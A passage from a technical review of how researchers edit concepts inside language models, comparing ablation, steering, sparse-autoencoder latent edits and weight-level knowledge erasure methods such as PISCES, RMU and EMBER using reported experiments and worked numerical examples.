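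The researchers tested this on four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which judged statements true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed in a single fact. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers set these neurons to various values and measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the verdict.

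Let a be a core neuron's value on one statement, a′ its value on the paired statement, and m the midpoint between them. Setting the neuron to the value v then corresponds to a dose

λ = 2(m − v)/(a′ − a)

The dose is 1 at the neuron's normal value, 0 at the midpoint and −1 at its value on the paired statement. If a component came into action only after a loss, its contribution would stay flat at first and then rise. But for 68 of the 81 components, the contribution E followed an approximately straight line between λ = −1 and λ = 1:

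E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the component's contribution when λ is 0, and γ is the slope. The slope was negative for 52 components, which makes them counterweights, and positive for 16, which reinforced the core neurons. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at doses in between, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model.

The formula also shows that setting a neuron to zero can be a mild disturbance for one pair of statements and an extreme one for another, so it is not a neutral way to remove the neuron's signal. If the neuron's value is 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, the midpoint is 3, and zero corresponds to a dose of 2 × 3/(1 − 5) = −1.5 for the true statement, which is beyond the neuron's value on the false one. If the two values are 3.5 and 2.5, zero corresponds to a dose of −6.

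Ablation by projection has the same problem, since it sets the component along a direction to zero. If texts unrelated to France have an average component of 1 along the France direction, zero is below their normal level. One could set the component to 1 instead, though the right level might vary with the text.

The evidence for counterweights comes mainly from one task and from the token right after the prompt. Ahmad and colleagues also selected the 81 components because their output weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so counterweights may be less common among other components. But they found the same pattern in the name task on GPT-2 Small, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed a straight line and all seven were counterweights. The experiments did not ablate concept directions like those for countries or languages, so the size of the effect for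 such directions is unknown.

### Ablation and negative steering

Ablation also looks weaker than it should when the estimated direction is imperfect, because part of the concept stays in place. Suppose an activation contains one unit of a concept along its true direction, and the estimate v is 0.8 times the true direction plus 0.6 times an unrelated, perpendicular one. Projecting out v subtracts 0.8v, which leaves 0.36 units of the concept and adds −0.48 units along the unrelated direction. Steering with −1.25v would remove the concept entirely but add −0.75 units along the unrelated direction.

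*A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* may contain an example. Nanda, Blank and Bhatia noticed four Chinese tokens, with meanings such as "what does this mean" and "this sentence", in the J-lens readouts of Qwen 3.6 27B when the genre or context of a sentence was unclear. Ablating the tokens' vectors had little effect, but negative steering made the model less likely to recognise a pun, continue a poem in rhyme, or respond to a hint that it should use wordplay. In an example picked to illustrate the effect, the researchers gave the model the sentence "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat." The unedited model explained the pun, while the steered model listed the benefits of eggs.

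If the J-lens vectors capture only part of what the model uses to recognise the pun, ablation would leave enough for it to succeed, and stronger steering would remove more. But steering can also push the activations into a state the model rarely enters, and then the missed puns would not show that the model normally needs these vectors. The researchers used the strongest steering that kept the model coherent and scored only coherent, on-topic replies. This is reasonable for testing whether the vectors matter, but it would be too lenient for testing selectivity, because it excludes the most obviously damaged replies. The results are also preliminary, with two prompts for each kind of task and 50 replies per prompt.

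### Early and late layers

The layer at which a researcher intervenes affects how much of the concept disappears and what else changes. More layers follow an early edit than a late one, and these later layers can rebuild the concept or pass the disturbance on to other computations.

Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, found that ablation damaged other capabilities least in late layers. This contradicted the paper's prediction that the best balance between removal and damage would be in the middle of the range of layers where a concept takes shape. The choice of layer made little difference to how much of the concept the ablation removed in the Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT models, but it mattered more in Qwen and Gemma. Qwen and Gemma are newer and have a different architecture, so it is unclear which property is responsible.

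A companion paper, *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026), measured how well a model's activations separate texts with a concept from texts without it, using the distance between the two groups' average activations divided by the spread within the groups. In three models, Henry studied 42 cases in which a concept took shape in several separate ranges of layers, and ablated the concept just after each range. In 40 of the 42 cases, the deepest ablation reduced the separation at the final layer most. This is consistent with the model having fewer layers left to rebuild the concept, but measuring at the final layer also favours edits made close to it.

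Even the best single ablation removed only part of the separation. Ablating at all sites together never beat the best single site in the 26 cases on Pythia 6.9B and GPT-2 XL, but it did in 13 of 16 cases on Qwen 2.5 7B. An early ablation changes the activations that reach later layers, so a later direction estimated on the unedited model may no longer fit. Henry's experiment can't show whether this mismatch or a real difference in how the models store concepts explains the results.

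A concept's direction also changes with depth. Across 29 models and 17 concepts, the directions at the start and end of such a range of layers had an average cosine similarity of 0.285. Removing the starting direction from an activation at the end would reduce the concept's reading there by about 8 percent (0.285 squared). Ablating at several layers therefore usually requires a separate direction for each layer, which the J-lens provides.

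Henry measured activations, not the model's output. An experiment on Claude tested the output and found that early and late ablation can have opposite effects on it. The researchers used 63 descriptions that imply a concept without naming it, such as a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a climb up a famous iron tower. They asked the model to name either the country described or a different one, and ablated the J-lens vector for the implied concept, in this case France.

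Ablating the France vector in late layers made the model less likely to say "France", whether the question called for France or a different country. Ablating it in early layers, within the range where J-lens vectors are informative, left the model's ability to name France almost unchanged. But when the model had to name a different country, it said "France" about five times as often. An equally large edit to another concept of the same kind increased these errors much less. The model apparently uses the France vector in early layers to avoid the word and in late layers to say it. Someone who only tested whether the model could name France would have concluded that the early ablation was harmless, and could have mistaken the late suppression of the word for removal of the concept.

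## How can a sparse dictionary make an edit narrower?

An estimated concept direction often mixes the concept with whatever else differed between the example texts. With a sparse dictionary, researchers can split the direction into parts and edit only the part that represents the concept.

### One mixed direction, four features

Suppose d₁, d₂, d₃ and d₄ are the directions of four features, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. A researcher wants to remove the first, France, but has measured the concept vector

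v = 0.7d₁ + 0.5d₂ + 0.5d₃ + 0.1d₄

The other three features might be wine, travel and capital letters, all of which were more common in the example texts about France. The vector has length 1 because 0.49 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.01 = 1.

Now take a text about Australian wine with the activation 2d₂, which contains nothing of France. Its dot product with v is 1, so ablation by projection subtracts v once:

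h′ = 2d₂ − v = −0.7d₁ + 1.5d₂ − 0.5d₃ − 0.1d₄

The ablation removes a quarter of the wine feature and adds negative amounts of three features that were absent, including France itself. If the dictionary contains the four directions, latent 1 is already zero on this text, so setting it to zero changes nothing.

If a text about French wine has the activation 3d₁ + 2d₂, zeroing latent 1 leaves exactly 2d₂. Projecting out v instead leaves 0.83d₁ + 0.45d₂ − 1.55d₃ − 0.31d₄, which keeps more than a quarter of the France component (d₁) and loses more than three quarters of the wine component (d₂).

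Projecting out d₁ alone would have worked just as well here, because the four directions are perpendicular. The dictionary is useful because it supplies d₁, but it can't help with shared use.

### Encoding, editing and rebuilding

With a sparse autoencoder, the edit has five steps:

1. Encode the activation h to get the latents, z = ReLU(Uh + b).
2. Find the latents that stand for the concept, for example by comparing their average values on texts with and without it.
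3. Set those latents to new values and keep all the others, which gives z′.
4. Rebuild the activation from the edited latents, Dz′ + c.
5. Add back the original reconstruction error, h − (Dz + c).

The last two steps combine into

h′ = Dz′ + c + h − Dz − c = h + D(z′ − z)

This extends the earlier formula for a single latent to several at once.

Without the fifth step, the model would run on an imperfect copy of its activation. Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (2024) reports the effect of this on GPT-2 XL, an older open model, using a dictionary with 131,072 latents. Replacing the activations at one layer with their reconstructions, without any edit, raised the model's average loss on text from 2.88 to 3.06, a rise of about 20 percent in perplexity.

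Adding the error back has a drawback too, because it restores any part of the concept that the dictionary missed. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, saw a sign of this when they exchanged latents to try to make a model treat one sentence as another. When the dictionary reconstructed activations less accurately, the output stayed further from the intended one, however many latents they exchanged.

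The directions come from training. In the version used by Cunningham and colleagues, and with constants added by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, the autoencoder minimises

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + |z₃| + …)

averaged over a large number of activations. The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error. The second, known as an L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' sizes multiplied by a constant λ, and a larger λ leaves fewer latents active. Each dictionary direction has to keep length 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could double every direction and halve every latent, which would halve the penalty without making anything sparser.

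The penalty also makes the latents too small, an effect called shrinkage. If an activation contains an amount a of a single direction, the loss is (a − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = a − λ/2. With a = 3 and λ = 0.6, the latent is 2.7. Zeroing it removes 2.7 units of the concept and leaves 0.3 in the reconstruction error.

### Two ways to calculate the latents

An encoder calculates all the latents in one step, each from a dot product, a constant and a ReLU. This is fast, but it can give wrong values when directions overlap. Suppose d₁ and d₂ have a cosine of 0.6, and the encoder computes each latent using the dot product with its own dictionary direction, as in the autoencoders of Cunningham and colleagues. On the activation 2d₂, the dot product with d₁ is 1.2. If the encoder's constant is zero, latent 1 is 1.2 even though its concept is absent. Zeroing it subtracts 1.2d₁, which does the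 same damage as projection.

A constant of −1.2 would prevent the false reading, but the encoder would then miss the concept in an activation of 1d₁. An encoder with separate reading vectors could read latent 1 along a vector perpendicular to d₂, but these vectors must still overlap with some other directions, as the model's own probes do.

Gradient pursuit calculates the latents by searching for a combination of directions that fits the activation. Blumensath and Davies (2008), in *Gradient Pursuits*, developed it for signal processing, where the same problem arises with sound and images. It starts with every latent at zero and a remainder r equal to the whole activation, and then repeats three steps:

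1. Take the dot product of r with every dictionary direction and select the direction with the largest one.
2. For all the directions selected so far, multiply each by its dot product with r and add up the results, which gives a vector q.
3. Calculate the step size s = (r · q)/(q · q). Add s times each dot product to the corresponding latent, and subtract sq from r.

Gradient pursuit stops after a set number of steps or when the residual r is small enough. On the activation 2d₂, the dot products are 1.2 for d₁ and 2 for d₂, so gradient pursuit selects d₂ and gives it the value 2. This leaves a residual of zero, so latent 1 stays at zero.

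The second and third steps matter when several features are active. For the activation 1d₁ + 2d₂, the first round selects d₂ with a value of 2.6, which is too high because it includes part of d₁. Later rounds add d₁ and bring the value of d₂ back towards 2. Matching pursuit, a simpler method, corrects only one latent at a time. Orthogonal matching pursuit is more exact and recalculates all the selected latents in every round, but it needs more computation and memory. Gradient pursuit approximates orthogonal matching pursuit while using about as much computation and memory as matching pursuit.

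Gradient pursuit can still choose the wrong directions. Suppose the dictionary also contains a direction d₃ halfway between d₁ and d₂, perhaps for French wine. The activation d₁ + d₂ then has a dot product of 1.6 with each of d₁ and d₂ but 1.79 with d₃. Gradient pursuit selects d₃, which fits perfectly, and stops. Zeroing latent 1 then changes nothing, although the activation contains France.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2025), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that an encoder of this kind cannot always find the right latents, even when another method could. The encoder saves work by learning one rule for all activations, but is less accurate as a result. The "amortisation gap" in the title is the gap between the encoder's latents and the best sparse ones. In their experiments, more sophisticated methods found the latents much more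 accurately with little extra computation.

An editor may not need greater accuracy, though. Bricken and colleagues tried several search methods but chose an encoder, partly because they worried that searching might be "too strong" and could recover features from an activation that the model itself cannot. An encoder resembles one of the model's own feed-forward blocks, so the model can plausibly recover any feature the encoder can. Google DeepMind shares the concern but thinks it matters less if one keeps a dictionary trained with an encoder and uses gradient pursuit only to calculate the latents.

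When Google DeepMind did this, the reconstructions preserved more of the model's performance for the same number of active latents. The researchers plotted the values of one latent, and the two methods agreed closely when it was strongly active but hardly at all when it was weakly active. The researchers don't know whether the weak values are noise. So if an edit zeroes a latent, the choice of method matters most on texts where the concept is barely present, where a selective edit should have the least effect.

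### A dictionary made from the vocabulary

*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* builds a dictionary from activations, without an autoencoder. It adds an activation whenever matching pursuit can't rebuild it closely enough from those already in the dictionary. This takes about 1 percent of the time needed to train a sparse autoencoder.

J-lens vectors form another kind of dictionary, in which each direction already has a token as its label. There are more J-lens vectors than activation dimensions, so combinations of them could in principle produce any activation, usually in many ways. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* therefore limits each combination to k vectors, with k normally up to 25, and allows only positive amounts of each. The J-space is the set of activations these combinations can produce. If activations had two dimensions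 and k were 1, the J-space would be a set of rays from the origin, one for each token.

The J-space component of an activation is the point in the J-space closest to it. The researchers approximate this point with gradient pursuit. Taking the 25 vectors with the largest dot products would give more redundant results. If "France" and "French" have similar vectors, both might have large dot products, but once gradient pursuit has subtracted the first vector's contribution, little of the activation may remain along the second.

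To estimate how many vectors are active at once, the researchers kept adding J-lens vectors until the next one improved the reconstruction by less than a random direction did. The count was typically about 25 in the middle layers and was close to zero in the first third of the model. The active vectors never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions explained. An edit confined to J-lens vectors therefore can't directly change most of what an activation contains.

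Twenty-five vectors represent fewer than 25 separate concepts. After Claude Sonnet 4.5 had read only the word "shark", its J-lens readout contained "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When the model read a list of 80 words from one category, nearly all 80 were in the readout after it had read only the first few. When the words were unrelated, the readout at any point contained only about six of those already read across all the middle layers combined, and only one or two in the single layer the researchers examined. Editing only the vector for "shark" may therefore leave much of the concept in place, while editing the vectors for all the related words would also affect the model's concept of whales.

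To cover words of several tokens, such as "photosynthesis", the researchers tried a method they call a template lens. For each of about 12,700 words, they had Claude write short passages that the word would naturally follow, and averaged the model's activations at the end of these passages. They then subtracted the average for other words and corrected for directions in which activations vary a lot anyway. When they swapped the resulting vector for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven", the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* changed from Russian to German. These swaps worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens. But the method sometimes picks up the eventual answer instead of the concept that leads to it, so its vectors may be less pure than J-lens vectors.

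A learned dictionary includes many directions that J-lens vectors don't capture, so one needs it to edit those features. The researchers also trained sparse autoencoders on Claude and checked how many of their directions lined up with a small number of J-lens vectors. Leaving aside directions that mainly make the model output a particular token, at most about 15 percent of the dictionary matched in any layer. The unmatched directions mostly dealt with syntax and bookkeeping. One responded to the loop variable in code that counts down, and another to the first digit of a page range in a citation.

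### How much of a concept vector does the work?

A sparse edit can leave out most of a measured concept vector if that part is irrelevant to the behaviour a researcher wants to change. Two experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 tested this by splitting concept vectors into a J-space component and a remainder.

The researchers recorded the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about France", and did the same for other concepts. To get each concept's vector, they subtracted the average activation over 100 other concepts. They then used gradient pursuit to select 16 J-lens vectors, which together made up the concept vector's J-space component. This component held only 6 to 7 percent of the concept vector's variance (its squared length). The researchers then returned to the test in which the model picks an item, such as a sport, before naming it. They swapped items using either the J-space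 component or the remainder, scaled to the same size.

The second experiment used 90 questions that require an unspoken intermediate step. Its main results appeared earlier as evidence that later layers can write a concept back. The researchers estimated the direction for an intermediate such as China by averaging activations over prompts that implied China through different clues and asked different things about it, then subtracting the average over all intermediates. 25 J-lens vectors accounted for roughly 10 to 15 percent of the variance.

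| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item: new item among the top five answers | Intermediate step: new answer in first place |
|---|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the relevant J-lens amounts held fixed | 0% | 6% |

In both experiments, a small part of the vector had most of the effect. However, the first experiment scaled both components to the same length, whereas the J-space component, with 6.5 percent of the variance, has only about a quarter of the original vector's length. The result therefore shows that the J-space component has far more effect for its size, not that it supplies 59 parts of the original vector's effect and the remainder only 5. The naming test also favours J-lens vectors, because the researchers constructed them from their effect on what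 the model says. The questions with an intermediate step are better evidence, because the model answers them without naming the concept it has to use.

Neither experiment measured off-target effects. An edit that leaves out more than 90 percent of a concept vector's variance should not affect whatever else the omitted part represents, such as the wording of the prompts used to measure the vector. But many computations use the remaining part, so editing it may disturb fewer unrelated features and still change many answers about the concept.

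### Cleaning up steering vectors

Learned dictionaries can separate the useful part of a steering vector from the rest, though results so far are mixed. Google DeepMind tested this on a vector that makes GPT-2 XL write angrily. Earlier researchers had made the vector by subtracting the activations for "Calm" from those for "Anger". On the last token of "Anger", one latent accounted for 16 percent of the total activation across all latents, and the texts that activated it were clearly about anger. For the same rise in the model's loss on ordinary text, adding only that latent's direction produced continuations with angry words more often than adding the original vector did.

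The same approach failed for weddings. The original vector was the difference between "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly". Its largest latents were easy to interpret, and included two for the word "wedding", one for plurals and several for spaces, which appeared only because the researchers had padded one prompt to match the length of the other. A vector made only from the latents that looked relevant steered much worse than the original. Some latents active on the negative sentence turned out to be important, and the team could not explain why. Steering improved when they kept the original vector and projected out two of the directions for spaces. The researchers could recognise clearly irrelevant parts more easily than they could identify everything that mattered.

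Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, use the dictionary before they calculate the concept vector. For each latent, they compare its values on texts with and without the concept:

score = |average with concept − average without| / (variance with concept + variance without)

One method is to select the k latents with the highest scores, multiply them by a factor m on every text, rebuild the activations, and add back the reconstruction error. The next step is to calculate a difference in means or train a probe as usual.

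For difference in means, this is the same as multiplying the selected parts of the vector by m. In the four-feature example, if the method selects only latent 1 and m is 10, the vector becomes 7d₁ + 0.5d₂ + 0.5d₃ + 0.1d₄. Scaled back to length 1, it is about 0.99d₁ + 0.07d₂ + 0.07d₃ + 0.01d₄. The unwanted parts remain but make up much less of the vector. Projecting it out of the wine text 2d₂ would add −0.14d₁ instead of −0.7d₁ and leave 99.5 percent of the wine feature. If the method also selects the wine latent based on its score, it amplifies the wine part along with the concept.

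Zhao and colleagues tested steering on Llama 3.1 8B with six concepts, including political speech, Amazon reviews and sycophancy. Using 50 prompts per concept, they measured the gain from steering in the percentage of replies with the desired property. On average, denoising raised this gain from 10 to 19 percentage points for probes and from 19 to 26 for difference in means. The largest improvement was for political speech with difference in means, from 20 to 36 points, and the smallest was for corrigibility, from 28 to 30. Amplifying latents outside the selected set instead usually made steering worse, which supports the view that those latents were mostly noise.

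With 50 prompts, a single reply changes the score by 2 points, so several of the individual improvements are small. Denoising also adds two settings, k and m, and the researchers tried 35 combinations of them on Llama, so some of the gain may come from tuning. More importantly for selectivity, the study didn't measure off-target effects. It did rate how relevant replies were to the topic, but only for replies that already had the desired property, and the average hardly changed. These results show only that a cleaner vector steers better, though it should also disturb other concepts less at the same strength.

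### Does sparsity itself help?

An autoencoder learns a new set of directions whether or not its latents are sparse. Researchers can test what sparsity contributes by training a second autoencoder that differs only in its sparsity penalty.

Cunningham and colleagues edited latents in a task where a model has to name who received something. They ran Pythia-410M, a small open model, on a sentence whose right answer was one name, and replaced latents with their values from a sentence whose right answer was another. They measured how many latents they had to replace, and how far they had to move the activation, to bring the model's predictions to a given distance from those for the second sentence. A sparse dictionary needed fewer replacements and smaller edits than the directions of greatest variation in the activations. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage.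 This shows that sparse latents isolate the information about the name more tightly. The researchers did not test whether the smaller edits also did less damage elsewhere.

Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026), in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, looked more directly at changes to things other than the target. They gave three small models, Qwen3-4B, Phi-3-Mini and Llama 3.1 8B, a map of a grid with walls and asked for a path from start to goal. They steered the models towards a short path, a long one, or a safe one that keeps away from walls. They edited the queries in one middle layer instead of the residual stream. A query is the vector an attention head uses to select which earlier positions to take information from.

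The researchers trained one autoencoder per attention head and averaged the latents for each type of path to get three reference points. To steer towards safe paths, say, they changed the latents in small steps that increased

exp(−D_safe) / (exp(−D_safe) + exp(−D_short) + exp(−D_long))

where each D is the squared distance from the current latents to a reference point. Ideally, the latents would approach the safe reference point while their distances to the other two stayed the same. The researchers call any change in those two distances non-target drift.

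They compared autoencoders trained with the usual L1 penalty and with an L2 penalty, which adds up the squares of the latents. The L1 penalty falls by the same amount for every 0.01 taken off a latent, however small the latent already is, so many latents end up at exactly zero. The L2 penalty falls by less and less as a latent shrinks, so latents become small but few reach zero.

The comparison covered three models, three types of path and two penalty strengths, 0.003 and 0.03. The L1 autoencoders had less non-target drift for every model and type of path. The difference was greatest at the higher strength, where drift with L2 was up to 4.9 times as large. Both kinds of autoencoder reached the target about equally well, so the lower drift with L1 was not just a result of moving less towards the target.

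This is the most direct evidence that sparsity makes an edit narrower, but it is based on distances between latents, and a smaller distance in either autoencoder's latent space need not mean a smaller change in behaviour. The comparison also relies on normalised distances, because the two autoencoders have different latents.

In the same study, the researchers also applied the step-by-step steering to the raw queries, without an autoencoder, and counted how often the model produced an invalid path, such as one that ran through a wall. Invalid paths are an off-target effect, because the steering was supposed to change only the type of path. The rate of invalid paths was 0.5 to 6.6 percentage points lower with the sparse latents than with the raw queries in all nine combinations of model and path type. On Qwen, for instance, when the target was a short path, 21.0 percent of paths were invalid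 with the sparse latents and 26.7 percent with the raw queries, while the success rates were almost the same, at 55.5 and 54.0 percent. The improvement in behaviour was consistent but much smaller than the difference in drift.

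## Do dictionary edits do better than simpler ones?

A researcher can change what a model writes or knows without a sparse dictionary, for example by asking for the concept in the prompt, fine-tuning the model (training it further on examples), or adding or removing a plain direction such as a difference in means. Training a dictionary takes much more compute than finding one direction, so unless someone has already published a dictionary for the model, dictionary edits have to be more effective or more selective to justify the extra compute.

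### Steering towards a concept

AxBench compares these methods for steering. Wu and colleagues took its 500 concepts from the published labels of sparse autoencoder latents, so every concept had a latent that was supposed to represent it. They steered Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at two layers each, while the models answered ten everyday instructions per concept. Another language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept, how relevant it was to the instruction, and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

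score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

An answer that gets 1 for the concept and 2 for each of the other two scores 1.5 overall, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. A method therefore can't do well by making the model repeat the word "bridge".

In the table, detection is how often a method ranks a text with the concept above a text without it. Steering is the average score over both models and all layers.

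| Method | Detection | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 93% | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (three kinds) | – | 0.615–0.741 |
| Rank-one representation fine-tuning | 94% | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 94% | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its label | 70% | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen by how well it detects the concept | 92% | 0.157 |

Wu and colleagues introduced rank-one representation fine-tuning, which learns a single vector w. They detect the concept as a probe does, by taking the dot product of w with each activation. During training, they also add w to the activations, in proportion to the largest dot products in the text, and adjust w to make example answers with the concept more likely. They then steer with w as with any other direction. Steering with an SAE latent also adds a single vector, but w scored more than three times as high, so the low SAE score isn't a limit on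 what one direction can do. Training on example answers doesn't guarantee a good vector, though. Another method, which trained a vector only to make the answers more likely, scored 0.026.

The comparison is a little unfair to the dictionary because the supervised methods learned from labelled texts and the autoencoder did not. The latents' labels also came from an automatic process that tends to describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts. But when Wu and colleagues used the labelled texts to choose a better latent, detection rose from 70 to 92 percent and steering did not improve. The results also varied by concept. Difference in means beat the labelled latent in 59 percent of comparisons, counting ties as half a win, so the latent was better for a substantial minority.

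AxBench doesn't test whether steering affects off-target concepts. Its relevance and fluency scores would fall if the model ignored the instruction or wrote nonsense. But if a model is steered toward bridges and asked about gardening, an answer that mentions a bridge could get full marks even if the same steering made the model wrong about rivers. The benchmark therefore measures only part of selectivity, namely which methods can introduce a concept without ruining the answer.

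Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that researchers have been choosing the wrong latents. Latents are usually labelled by the texts that activate them, but a latent that activates on a concept in the input won't necessarily make the model write about it. They scored each latent on how well it describes the input and on its effect on the output, and found that few scored high on both. Discarding latents with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective, and so competitive with supervised methods. If the same factor applied to the AxBench average of 0.165, SAE latents would score between 0.33 and 0.50, which is better than difference in means but well below prompting. The study's judge rated whether an answer stayed on the instruction's topic, however uninformative it was, so these results don't measure off-target effects either.

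Using more latents doesn't solve the selection problem. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested several ways of ranking latents on three tasks. Adding more of the top-ranked latents didn't steadily improve steering with any of these methods. Beyond a certain number, latents with little effect, or with the opposite effect, began to outweigh the useful ones.

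A plain direction also did better than a dictionary-based one at choosing the language a model writes in. Lamsiyah and colleagues tested both on Llama 3.1 8B with CLaS-Bench, which scores steered answers on language and relevance. Difference in means scored 84.5 when calculated on the activations and 42.3 when calculated on SAE latents. The best settings for the two versions used different layers, so the dictionary may not explain the whole gap.

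Dictionaries have done better at suppressing a concept, although against a weaker alternative, the individual numbers in a model's activations. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared latents with these numbers in Gemma 2 2B. For news articles on four topics, about 30 percent of the numbers with the highest average values were the same for all four. For the latents of a dictionary with 16,000 directions, the share was about 10 percent.

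They also devised an edit that depends on a latent's value. For each value x, it estimates the probability π that x came from a text with the target concept, assuming that all concepts are equally common, and replaces x with (1 − π)x. Suppose there are two concepts and a value of 5 is four times as common with the target as with the other. Then π is 0.8, and the edit reduces the latent from 5 to 1. It doesn't change unusually high or low values because the estimate is unreliable there. With this kind of partial suppression, editing latents removed concepts more precisely than editing the individual numbers. But those numbers have no particular meaning, so this doesn't show that latents would work better than a well-chosen direction.

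### Erasing knowledge from the weights

Steering and ablation work only while someone intervenes on the running model. A permanent edit has to change the weights, usually through fine-tuning. PISCES, a method from *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025), uses a dictionary instead.

A feed-forward block's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, where each v is part of the model's weights and each a depends on the text. A dictionary that can decompose the outputs can therefore also decompose the vectors themselves. PISCES has three steps:

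1. Calculate which tokens each dictionary direction promotes or suppresses most, keep the directions whose tokens mostly relate to the concept, and check them by hand.
2. Find the vectors v that contain a large amount of any of these directions.
3. Set the corresponding latents to negative values and rebuild the vectors.

The method selects latents by their effect on the output, as Arad and colleagues recommend. It leaves most vectors unchanged because each rebuilt vector differs slightly from the original, and over many vectors these errors would damage the model.

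Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased eleven concepts, including baseball, golf and Harry Potter, from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the edited models open-ended questions about each concept and about similar domains, such as *The Lord of the Rings* and Marvel for Harry Potter. They then fine-tuned the models on texts that discussed the concept but did not contain the answers, and asked about the concept again. If accuracy recovers after this relearning, the edit hid the knowledge without removing it.

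The table compares PISCES with three methods that use no dictionary. RMU fine-tunes the model to replace its activations on the concept with random ones, ELM trains a small update to the weights, and MEMIT edits individual facts. All figures are percentages of the unedited model's accuracy.

| Model | Method | Target | Similar domains | MMLU | Target after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | MEMIT | 16 | 38 | 57 | 52 |
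| | ELM | 15 | 54 | 89 | 85 |
| | RMU | 22 | 77 | 92 | 79 |
| | PISCES | 14 | 84 | 97 | 52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MEMIT | 25 | 59 | 93 | 101 |
| | ELM | 21 | 71 | 98 | 103 |
| | RMU | 8 | 87 | 99 | 93 |
| | PISCES | 8 | 88 | 99 | 65 |

On Gemma, PISCES removed about as much of the target as ELM while doing far less damage to similar domains. PISCES scores 0.85, RMU 0.78 and ELM 0.66 on the harmonic mean of the share of target accuracy removed and the share of similar-domain accuracy kept. But on Llama, PISCES scores 0.90 and RMU 0.89, a difference well within the margin of error. The dictionary's clearest advantage on Llama is resistance to relearning. Fine-tuning brought back nearly all the knowledge that RMU had seemed to remove.

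PISCES worked best on concepts that clearly matched latents in the dictionary, such as golf, baseball and the Republic of Ireland, and worst on concepts that didn't, such as uranium. A latent for sports in general did not count as a match for baseball. Across the concepts, better matches correlated with lower accuracy on the target after the edit (−0.72).

How well PISCES does also depends on the question format. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) tested erasure with multiple-choice questions and left PISCES out of its main comparison because it did so poorly. PISCES mainly stops the model from producing the answer, and the model may still be able to select it from four options.

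Suslik and colleagues suspected that part of the knowledge survives in the token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. The embedding of "Hogwarts" may already contain information about Harry Potter, and editing the feed-forward blocks would not remove it. Their method, EMBER, breaks the embeddings down into shared directions and restricts each direction to the 1 percent of tokens that contain most of it. It then selects the directions that belong mainly to tokens from texts about the concept, and subtracts them from the embeddings of tokens that occur in those texts but not in a sample of neutral texts. The directions also form a sparse dictionary, though they come from matrix factorisation instead of an autoencoder.

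They erased 18 concepts from Gemma and Llama and combined EMBER with other methods, including RMU and CRISP, which uses SAE latents to select what fine-tuning should suppress. The figures below are ordinary accuracies on four-option multiple-choice questions, so guessing scores 25 percent and they aren't directly comparable with the PISCES results.

| Model | Method | Target | Similar domains | MMLU | Target after relearning |
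|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Unedited | 73 | 89 | 54 | – |
| | RMU | 43 | 72 | 50 | 56 |
| | RMU and EMBER | 30 | 81 | 52 | 47 |
| | CRISP | 33 | 71 | 53 | 55 |
| | CRISP and EMBER | 29 | 82 | 53 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Unedited | 84 | 92 | 65 | – |
| | RMU | 23 | 78 | 62 | 70 |
| | RMU and EMBER | 22 | 82 | 62 | 47 |
| | CRISP | 37 | 77 | 59 | 76 |
| | CRISP and EMBER | 27 | 79 | 60 | 52 |

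Adding EMBER reduced both the damage to similar domains and the recovery after relearning. It may reduce the damage because it removes part of the knowledge from the embeddings, so the other method doesn't have to change the remaining weights as aggressively. On Llama, combining EMBER with a similar factorisation of the feed-forward blocks gave the lowest accuracy after relearning, 35 percent. Without EMBER, the dictionary gave no consistent advantage. CRISP removed more of the target than RMU on Gemma but less on Llama, and did similar damage to neighbouring domains.

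A control experiment supports EMBER's choice of directions. On Llama, EMBER alone reduced accuracy on the target from 84 to 46 percent, while adding random noise of the same size and adjustable strength to the same embeddings reduced it only to 77 percent. EMBER also did somewhat more damage to similar domains, where accuracy was 85 percent, compared with 91 percent with noise.

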